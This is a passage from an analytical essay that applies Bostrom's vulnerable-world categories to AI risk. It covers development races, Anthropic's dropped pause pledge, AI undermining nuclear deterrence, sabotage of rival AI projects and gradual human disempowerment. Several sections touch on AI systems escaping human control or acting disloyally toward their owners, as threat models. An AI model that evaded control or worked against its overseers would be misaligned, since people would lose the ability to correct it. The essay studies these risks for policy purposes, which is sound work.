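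In a preliminary 2022 draft of the same work, Stafford and colleagues add that safety research can partly defeat itself. If researchers make the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer, rivals who had been avoiding it may start to use it, and the total risk can rise. Cappelen and colleagues' climber has a similar problem with her chalk, but in Stafford and colleagues' case the harm comes from how rivals react. In their model, further improvements always reduce the risk once the technology reaches a certain level of safety.

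*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers a possible pause, prompted by a September 2026 call from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety work can catch up. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is beyond what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

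When the firms are level, both pause if they are only a little beyond the safe limit, but race if they are far beyond it. One plausible reason is that a firm far past the limit would have to wait a long time for safety knowledge to catch up. Faster safety research does not rule out a race, even when it advances almost as fast as the firms can. In this model, two selfish firms can restrain themselves without a treaty, but only if they start early.

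*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which summarizes several recent models, reports that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that ignorance is safest, but the teams in that model choose once and never see whether anyone else has kept a promise, whereas firms that pause need some assurance that their rivals have paused too. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of trust. The old and new models mostly agree on the effect of the number of competitors. The same summary reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

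### Whether the winner would gain anything

All these models assume that there is a prize worth winning. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that there may be no such prize for states racing to superintelligence. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on these assumptions, a racing state faces three dangers. Its rivals might attack to stop it, it might lose control of what it builds, and even if it kept control, the system might destroy its democracy.

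Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to overwhelm the world's armies would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. To give a decisive advantage, the system would probably have to improve extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would keep up or intervene. Fast improvement leaves very little time to work out how to control the system, and a race draws resources away from that work. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general.

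The danger to democracy is less familiar. A system that gave a country power over all others would give the few people who controlled the system similar power over their fellow citizens. Control might rest with one company, a project leader or part of the security services, and a coup would become far easier for whoever held it. Katzke and Futerman think this undermines the most common reason for racing, which is to protect liberal democracy from an authoritarian rival.

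They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other holds back, and races only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits their definition only if the column player's payoff comes first.)

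With these numbers, very little trust would be enough to justify holding back. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth, about 11 per cent. But if the payoff for racing alone were 11 instead of 2, the table would describe a prisoner's dilemma, and racing would be better however much each side trusted the other. The argument therefore depends on the claim that winning alone is worse than nobody racing.

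Katzke and Futerman also describe how a state might race despite understanding the danger. In their example, the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it regards a Chinese victory as no better than a loss of control, so it builds. An agreement that lowered its estimate of the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, similarly use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

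I find no conflict here with the Type-2a classification.

Bostrom's superpowers in the "safe first strike" story also attack out of fear and would both prefer peace. A trust dilemma is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, but while the trust is missing, the incentive to race is just as real. The argument also applies less to companies, which can race for customers and revenue even if nobody expects a decisive military advantage. Leaders who are confident they can control their own system will see more value in winning than Katzke and Futerman do.

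### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2026 policy change is an example of a company reasoning this way. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

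Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It changed its promises because of what it expected rivals to do, as the bomb-makers in Castle Bravissimo might have acted on their fears about Germany.

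Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons other than competition. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that governments had been slow to act on safety and had come to put competitiveness first, and that one company might be unable to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. A developer with no rivals would still have had trouble with the tests and the safeguards, though it could have taken more time over them.

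Under the new policy, some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. It makes no similar promise for a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation in Bostrom's note.

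These promises bear on whether the race is a Type-2a or a Type-0 vulnerability, which depends on what a developer would do without competitors. Anthropic says it would wait. Its first promise also resembles the leader's behaviour in the 2013 model, where the leader takes more safety precautions when its lead is bigger. Its second promise is the kind of conditional cooperation that suits a trust dilemma.

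In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund object that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a real pause would have been a believable warning because it would have hurt Anthropic, and that it might have pushed others to deal with the collective problem. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If the problem really is collective, they argue, Anthropic ought to press harder for regulation.

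Even so, Williams and Freund end up mildly in favour of the change. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and from its second version the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive response. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break, and they note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The new policy adds regular public risk reports, though Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

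The episode is good evidence that competition affects what a developer is willing to promise, but not that Anthropic has released a model it believed to be catastrophically dangerous. A company that simply wanted more revenue could give the same explanation, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. This hardly matters for Bostrom's classification, since profit and fear of a worse rival are both ordinary motives. Anthropic is not alone in its view. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

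### Whether companies are "powerful actors"

Bostrom mostly has states in mind, and in his conclusion he refers to the incentives facing "a few powerful state actors". But his definition of Type-2a says only "powerful actors", and his note on superintelligence refers to a "developer" without saying whether it is a company or a government. In the 2013 model the competitors are "teams", and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms, which face the same race to the bottom on safety.

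The definition depends on what an actor can do, so a company would count as a powerful actor if a single launch could devastate civilization, as the launch of a superintelligence might. No AI release has yet done anything close to that, so applying Type-2a to today's companies assumes that the systems they are racing to build will be far more dangerous than the ones they sell. Katzke and Futerman think that only well-resourced states could command the laboratories, data centres and chip factories needed to build the first superintelligence. If they are right, a commercial race would become a race between states before it reached the most dangerous stage.

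Companies also differ from states in having a government above them. An American law could make two American companies wait, whereas two superpowers have no higher authority that could do the same to them. A race between the companies can therefore continue only as long as their government allows it. The government might allow it for fear that a foreign rival would pull ahead, and in that case the states are the powerful actors, even if companies build the AI.

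## AI as a reason for states to strike first

AI could give states a reason to use force on purpose, whereas in a race to build AI nobody intends the disaster. This Type-2a reading is Bostrom's own. He lists artificial intelligence and vast swarms of killer drones among the future technologies that might create a real version of his "safe first strike", but he does not develop the idea for AI. Other writers describe two main routes: AI could help a state find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons, or a state could attack a rival's AI project to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage.

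### Why the ability to hit back keeps the peace

The Cold War standoff was more stable once each superpower had a second-strike capability, the ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. This made a first strike pointless. It also made a false alarm less likely to start a war, because a side whose radar showed incoming missiles could wait and still be able to retaliate.

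Bostrom notes that before the superpowers had secure second-strike forces, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Most ways of protecting the weapons had drawbacks. The United States kept some bombers constantly in the air, which was expensive and made an accidental or unauthorized attack more likely. Hardened silos could protect one side's missiles, but an arsenal large enough to be safe in silos could also threaten the other side's. Submarines seemed the best protection, and in 1985 the Soviet Union added road-mobile missile launchers.

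Even submarines may have been less safe than people believed. In note 19, Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a time when the Americans could identify individual Soviet submarines and knew exactly where they were. This suggests that a state can lose the secrecy of its submarines without realizing it, though a first strike would still have been unsafe because the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

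An attacker needs to destroy nearly all of the defender's weapons. Suppose the defender has 200 separate weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average two would survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13 per cent. If the chance of destroying each weapon rose to 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying all 200 would rise to 82 per cent. When an attacker is already very good, a small improvement in tracking or accuracy can therefore greatly improve its odds.

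### How AI could expose hidden weapons

In note 20, Bostrom writes that advances in remote sensing, data processing, AI, drones and nuclear delivery systems already threaten deterrence, especially for states with small and unsophisticated arsenals. He cites *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017), which argues that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their weapons. According to King's College London's summary of a talk by Lieber, hardening protects weapons less now that attacking weapons are more accurate, and better sensors have made concealment less effective. AI adds to this danger, but some of it would exist without AI.

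*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, reports that the United States, China and Russia were already sharply increasing their spending on finding each other's mobile missiles. It warns of arms races, because a state can make up for its rival's better tracking by building more weapons.

The most detailed recent case for AI as a threat to deterrence comes from Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He lists six things that an attacker has to do at once:

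- stop the defender from launching its missiles on warning, before the attack lands;
- find and destroy its submarines;
- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
- destroy its silos;
- intercept any missiles that survive;
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Pimpale argues that cost, more than physical limits, has made this impossible so far. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites to find mobile launchers and the wakes of moving submarines. It could also afford laser satellites to detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow them.

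Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is too expensive to be worthwhile. Pimpale points out that it would make sense if interceptors cost $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million. But that would require the price of interceptors to fall a hundredfold, and the tenfold fall he forecasts would only make an interceptor cost as much as a missile.

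Even a tenfold fall in costs is a lot to expect. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending and production the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale replies that much of the price of components comes from engineering and testing. A device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. That may be true of specialized parts made in small numbers, but it's less convincing for tens of thousands of interceptors, which would still have to be built and launched.

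Other specialists are more sceptical. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. This is a strong objection for the United States, but it does little to reassure a country that relies on mobile launchers. Edward Geist thinks AI may make military deception more effective and so act as a "fog of war machine" that keeps deterrence intact, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours (2026) that they also doubt AI will end nuclear deterrence. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, reports the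 optimists' argument that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough to make an attacker hesitate.

The mere belief that a first strike might work could be dangerous, even before any state is able to disarm a major nuclear power. Nothing above shows that a state can do so today, or that AI will make it possible. Pimpale expects states worried about losing their deterrent to build more weapons, give themselves less time to decide and rely more on launching at the first warning. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes a worry that smaller nuclear states have a reason to "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before they lose the chance.

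An attack that went to plan would also fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which is about 1.2 billion deaths. Pimpale suggests that very accurate, low-yield weapons could disarm a country while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Devastation would require the attack to fail, or a frightened government to launch its full arsenal first. The prospect of winning with relatively few deaths could still make devastation more likely by making leaders more willing to attack.

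### Attacking a rival's AI project

Pimpale lists sabotaging a rival's AI training among the options for a state that is falling behind, but thinks it would work only if the state acted before the rival's lead became too large. That gives the state a reason to attack early.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, base a strategy on this incentive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence. The first state to get it might invent weapons that let it dominate all the others, perhaps including defences that made nuclear retaliation useless. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use its power peacefully. The rivals might start with spying and covert sabotage, then move on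 to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres.

"Mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, is a standoff in which states threaten to attack a rival's AI project before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They think sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres are hard to hide underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile.

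The hope is that a state expecting sabotage will not make the bid. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt this in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as objecting that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well carry on.

Some simple algebra, which neither side uses, shows what the disagreement depends on. Let V be what a state expects to gain from completing its project, k the chance that sabotage stops it, and c any extra cost of being sabotaged, beyond losing the project. Stopping is worth zero, and carrying on is worth (1 − k)V − kc. Stopping is therefore better only if

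k > V/(V + c)

If c is zero, as Rehman and colleagues' objection roughly assumes, carrying on is better unless sabotage is certain to work. If c is as large as V, the threat of sabotage deters whenever sabotage has more than a one-half chance of success. Because c includes the risk of a wider war as well as the money wasted on a ruined data centre, the threat deters best when it is most dangerous to carry out.

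Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue its project. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow it down, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but delaying a project achieves less than deterring a state from pursuing it.

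### Detection, thresholds and escalation

A state planning to strike first has to know how far its rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that this will be very difficult. Spies and satellites can look for chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. A state might therefore miss a real breakthrough, or see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistake this for a bid for dominance. Spying would also raise tensions, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal from it too.

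High stakes make mistaken attacks more likely. Suppose a government thinks domination by its rival would be ten times as bad as the harm it expects from attacking, and that sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of working. It should then attack if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the project will lead to domination. At 20 per cent, four out of five attacks would hit projects that would not have led to domination. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to do so, which closely resembles Bostrom's "safe first strike".

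Hendrycks and colleagues propose a threshold for sabotage: an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a threshold need not be exact. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by shutting down the power grid. But a grid failure would be obvious, and it would be much harder to tell from outside a laboratory when AI had gone from helping the researchers to replacing them.

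Escalation is the most serious objection for Bostrom's purposes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise states not to harden their projects in ways rivals would see as a drastic escalation. The drawback is that a project open to foreign sabotage is probably easier for criminals to break into as well.

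Hendrycks and Khoja mainly answer that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say their proposals, which include inspections and agreed steps of escalation, would give some order to a conflict that is coming anyway. If they are right about the incentive to strike first, that incentive supports a Type-2a classification even if their remedy fails.

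That classification comes from applying Bostrom's definition to their argument. It holds only if an attack on a data centre would lead to a war between nuclear powers, or something as bad, since wrecking a data centre does not itself devastate civilization. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* observes that great powers facing threats of this kind have sometimes launched preventive wars. "Sometimes" is alarming when both sides have nuclear weapons, but it is weaker than the "extremely likely" in Bostrom's hypothesis.

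### Robots and a ruler's own people

Bostrom also considers attacks motivated by gain rather than fear. Some scholars think that conquest is less profitable in modern economies than it once was, and that this has helped to keep the peace. Bostrom imagines that automated manufacturing could make physical resources more valuable and revive the economic motive for war. He doesn't mention AI here, but AI that could run factories is an obvious way this might happen.

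Bostrom mentions AI in note 48, in a special case of Type-2a where several regimes together devastate civilization by killing their own people. There would almost have to be several, since only India and China have as many as 1.2 billion inhabitants, roughly the number of deaths that would count as devastation. Bostrom supposes that political leaders would kill a very large part of their population if it helped them keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually backfire, because it would provoke revolts and wreck the economy. But a centralized AI police force could put down the revolts, and robots could replace the workers who were killed.

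Bostrom thinks that in many such scenarios the same technology would also weaken the ruler's motive for killing large numbers of people. He could stay in power by using an AI police force instead, and an automated economy would let him give everyone a high standard of living for a smaller share of the national income.

This reply is convincing if the ruler wants only safety and wealth, but less so if he hates part of the population. He would lose less by mass killing than before, so a weaker motive might be enough. But even if AI made a massacre possible, it would fall outside Type-2a if only an unusually cruel ruler would order it, because Type-2a depends on ordinary motives.

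## The view that AI risk builds up from many small steps (Type-2b)

In a Type-2b vulnerability, people acting from ordinary motives cause the damage through a great many acts, each too small to worry about, rather than through one momentous act such as a nuclear first strike or the launch of a superintelligence. Bostrom puts no AI risk in this category, so this section applies his definition to other people's arguments. Those arguments describe two different cases. In the first, the few companies that build the most capable AI take many small risks. In the second, firms, governments and consumers worldwide replace people with AI until people have little influence left.

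### Small steps by a few developers

A frontier developer decides whether to release a model two weeks early, hand one more task to an AI agent, or drop a test that has never found anything. Each step saves a little time and may add very little risk, so the developer may never face a clear choice about whether to put civilization at risk.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) comes close to describing superintelligence as a Type-2b problem, though he does not say which type he has in mind. He writes in a footnote that everyone has an individual incentive to help create it, "insofar as they can", even if the collective risk is enormous.

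Very few organizations can build a frontier model, but many people can contribute in smaller ways, by working for a developer, buying its shares or paying for a subscription. Each of them speeds the project up slightly, and if one refused, another would probably take their place. On this reading there are many insignificant actors, so Nielsen's remark fits Type-2b well. However, all their contributions go to a handful of companies, and if those companies stopped, the engineers and investors would do no harm. Global warming is different, because no small group of drivers could stop it by giving up their cars.

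Small handovers of work to AI can add up quickly. If a developer gave AI agents 2 per cent of its staff's remaining research work each week, the agents would be doing about 65 per cent of the work after a year, and probably no single week would have seemed like the time to stop.

However, a developer that delegates a lot of work to AI and checks the results well may be safer than one that delegates little and checks badly, so the share of work that AI does is not a measure of risk.

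### Whether many steps can stand in for many actors

Suppose that five developers take 200 small steps each, and that each step independently adds a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster. After all 1,000 steps the chance of disaster is 63 per cent, although no single step seemed worth worrying about. If one of the five takes no steps, the chance falls to 55 per cent.

If 1,000 separate actors take one step each, the chance of disaster is again 63 per cent, but one actor holding back lowers it by only about 0.04 of a percentage point. This is why Bostrom says that greater caution by a single actor "would do basically nothing" about a Type-2b vulnerability. In the example with five developers, by contrast, one cautious company makes a noticeable difference.

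Five companies can also negotiate with one another much more easily than a thousand can, and each can add up its own steps and limit the total, whereas a driver cannot limit everyone else's emissions. Having many steps can therefore explain why nobody notices the danger, just as having many actors can, but it cannot explain why nobody can organize a response.

A better way to classify the first case is to ask what the developers would do without rivals. If they would take fewer small risks, the problem is the race, and the case belongs in Type-2a. Type-2a doesn't require any single company's steps to be enough for devastation, since Bostrom allows several regimes to reach the threshold together. If the developers would take the same steps anyway, because each seems safe and nobody adds up the risks, the case is closer to Type-0. It would become Type-2b if building very powerful AI became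 so cheap that thousands of groups could do it and no single group mattered much.

### How people could lose influence gradually

A Type-2b vulnerability involves many actors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI seizing power or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but not by nature. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, for example by voting or going on strike, but Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence matters more. These systems need human work and thought to function, which limits how badly they can neglect people. The table sets out the argument for each system.

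| System | How people steer it on purpose | Why it needs people now | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strikes, boycotts, choosing what to buy | People do the work and spend the wages | AI does the work, and people have less to spend |
| State | Votes, protests, public consultation | People pay taxes and staff the police, army and courts | AI profits provide the taxes, and machines do the policing |
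| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderation | Ideas spread only through human minds | AI creates, chooses and spreads ideas |

The process starts with competition. A firm that lets AI make decisions about investment or supplies may act faster and better than its rivals, while one that insists on close human oversight falls behind. An AI worker can be copied for the price of the computing power, never gets tired, and requires no social security contributions from its employer. Expectations then speed up the shift to AI. If people think AI will soon take over an occupation, fewer train for it and firms spend less on teaching it, which leaves more of the work to AI.

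Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century. If AI does most of the work, much less money will reach workers by default, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed the profits from AI and gave the money to people, the problem would move from the economy to the state. People would rely on the government for their income, and a government funded by AI profits would no longer need its citizens' earnings, so it would have less reason to educate them or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues cite states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their people. A government funded by AI profits might also use AI to replace its police and soldiers, who can now refuse orders.

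The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them, which limits its harm, but that limit would not apply if AI systems could keep the ideology alive and spread it. Its early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little actual harm, but it shows that a pattern can spread partly because it is easy for machines to reproduce.

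Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and this can shift policies and attitudes in favour of more automation. Kulveit and colleagues admit they know of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, through shares or a basic income, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get even basic necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

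All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. That separates it from the misalignment that might count as Type-0, and makes it the best candidate for Type-2b among the AI risks discussed so far. The motives are ordinary, such as profit, convenience or a wish for company, and each decision has very little effect. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control similarly, as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than by one agent in a single event. But its scenario is based on gradual disempowerment, so it adds little independent support.

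The fit with Type-2b is imperfect. A government that automates its army is not an insignificant actor. The firms that replace their staff may also all rent their AI from the same few suppliers. If so, those suppliers could slow the process down, and part of the problem would look more like Type-2a. It is also unclear whether people who are prosperous but powerless have suffered devastation in Bostrom's sense.

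### Disasters without a culprit

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had told similar stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), where humanity dies out because of AI but no single person, organization or machine is the cause. In one story, automated companies trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from any company outside it.

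Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues in much the same way whichever agents carry out its parts. Wars and economies are his more obvious examples. If competition rewards full automation and one company declines to automate, another takes its customers and the result is nearly the same. This is why one actor's caution achieves little in Type-2b.

But competition does not explain the whole disaster. A company whose AI was loyal to its shareholders could join the production web, work as efficiently as any other, and still spend its profits on what the shareholders wanted. Competition would then explain the automation, but the harm to people would need another cause. The AI managers might not be loyal, the companies might use up things that nobody owns, such as clean air, or most people might own no shares. In that last case, a minority of humans would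 still be in charge, which could be terrible for everyone else but differs from the loss of control by humanity as a whole that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### From slow damage to sudden collapse

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy may keep growing while people lose their place in it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which a series of lesser disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes the catastrophe abruptly.

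Kasirzadeh compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. Bostrom illustrates Type-2b with a more severe version of the same problem, so her comparison is probably the closest anyone has come to placing AI in that category. She also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who contrasts nuclear weapons, which a few powerful actors control, with climate change, which results from the small effects of everyone's choices. This is very close to the difference between Type-2a and Type-2b. According to Kasirzadeh, nobody had previously applied the point to existential risks from AI.

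Her method is systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance in one part of a network affects the rest. A fault in one AI model might corrupt the data that other models learn from, and their errors might in turn mislead the automated systems that rely on them. A simple calculation, not taken from her paper, shows why such a network can seem safe until shortly before it fails. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. As long as R is below 1, a single fault leads on average to a total of

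1/(1 − R)

failures. That is 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. Once R reaches 1, nothing in the formula limits the damage. Connecting systems a little more closely each year might therefore do almost no visible harm for a long time and then a great deal. Bostrom suggests a similar way to make global warming worse, in which gases collect in the atmosphere with little noticeable effect before temperatures shoot up.

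Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Governments of every kind watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new ones have not appeared in large numbers. Society might survive any of these problems alone, but together they leave it too fragile to withstand a shock.

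Only some of this scenario belongs in Type-2b. The employers who automate and the users who share a convincing fake have ordinary motives, but someone who builds a pathogen to kill people does not. The scenario is alarming partly because it includes deliberate attacks that would be dangerous even in a healthy society. It also includes no estimate of how many disruptions society could absorb. Societies can repair damage, so they collapse only if it builds up faster than they repair it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries in her diagram of the process but assumes that society becomes more fragile overall.

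### How small a saving is enough

To give some idea of how strong the incentives have to be, Bostrom imagines a private act that saves each person a fraction X of a year's income but devastates civilization if half of humanity does it. He thinks an X below 1 per cent might be enough, citing how little most people give to global charity, though he adds that people may be willing to sacrifice more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

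Making people kinder would help only in a narrow range of cases. If it raised the saving needed to tempt half the population from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, it would prevent disaster only where the act saved between 1 and 2 per cent. Where the act saved 3 per cent, half the population would still do it.

Bostrom does not apply the example to automation, but it is easy to do so. Let w be the share of a firm's revenue that it spends on labour, f the fraction of that labour that AI can replace, and c the cost of the AI as a fraction of the cost of the workers it replaces. The firm then saves a share of its revenue equal to

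X = f × w × (1 − c)

If w is 60 per cent, roughly labour's share of American GDP, and AI costs half as much as the workers it replaces, then replacing a tenth of the labour saves 3 per cent of revenue. To save 1 per cent, the firm needs to replace only about one-thirtieth.

A person who turns down a saving of 3 per cent forgoes a little money, but a firm that does so may go bankrupt. If its profit margin is 2 per cent and its rivals pass the whole saving on to their customers, it will lose money when it matches their prices. The size of saving that a firm can afford to refuse therefore depends heavily on its profit margin, however scrupulous its managers are. Kulveit and colleagues likewise predict that those who resist the pressure to automate will eventually lose out to those who do not.

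The saving could also be much smaller. If the AI makes mistakes and people have to check its work, c might be 95 per cent instead of 50. Replacing a tenth of the labour would then save only 0.3 per cent of revenue, and many firms might not bother. Nielsen raises the possibility of an "AI danger tax", which could also reduce the private gain.

A more basic difference is that the act in Bostrom's example is antisocial, whereas automation often does good. Customers pay less, and the replaced workers may find better jobs. Automation causes the harm that Kulveit and colleagues fear only if people run out of other useful roles and find no other source of influence. A manager who automates a department can therefore sincerely believe that he is doing nothing wrong, and he may be right. This makes the incentive to automate harder to resist if the danger is real, but it also makes it less certain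 that the combined effect would be devastating.

### Whether people would resist

Earlier inventions destroyed some jobs and created others, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI might not follow this pattern. They say those inventions made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to more complicated work. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI might learn the more complicated work too. This is a good reason not to rely on the historical pattern, though it depends on AI eventually becoming better or cheaper than people at almost everything.

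Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), arguing that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their accounts, people drift towards disaster with little resistance, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, blame someone and organize. It may not matter whether AI caused a round of lay-offs, as long as the public believes it did.

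Jedlička's historical examples are only somewhat reassuring. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop the spread of power looms, and he concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. His better argument is that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better able to organize. American screenwriters, for instance, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

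Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict unrest and shut it down. Until a government acquires such systems, it still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and strikes can still hurt it. Resistance is therefore most likely to work while people are hard to replace, but that is also when the danger is least obvious.

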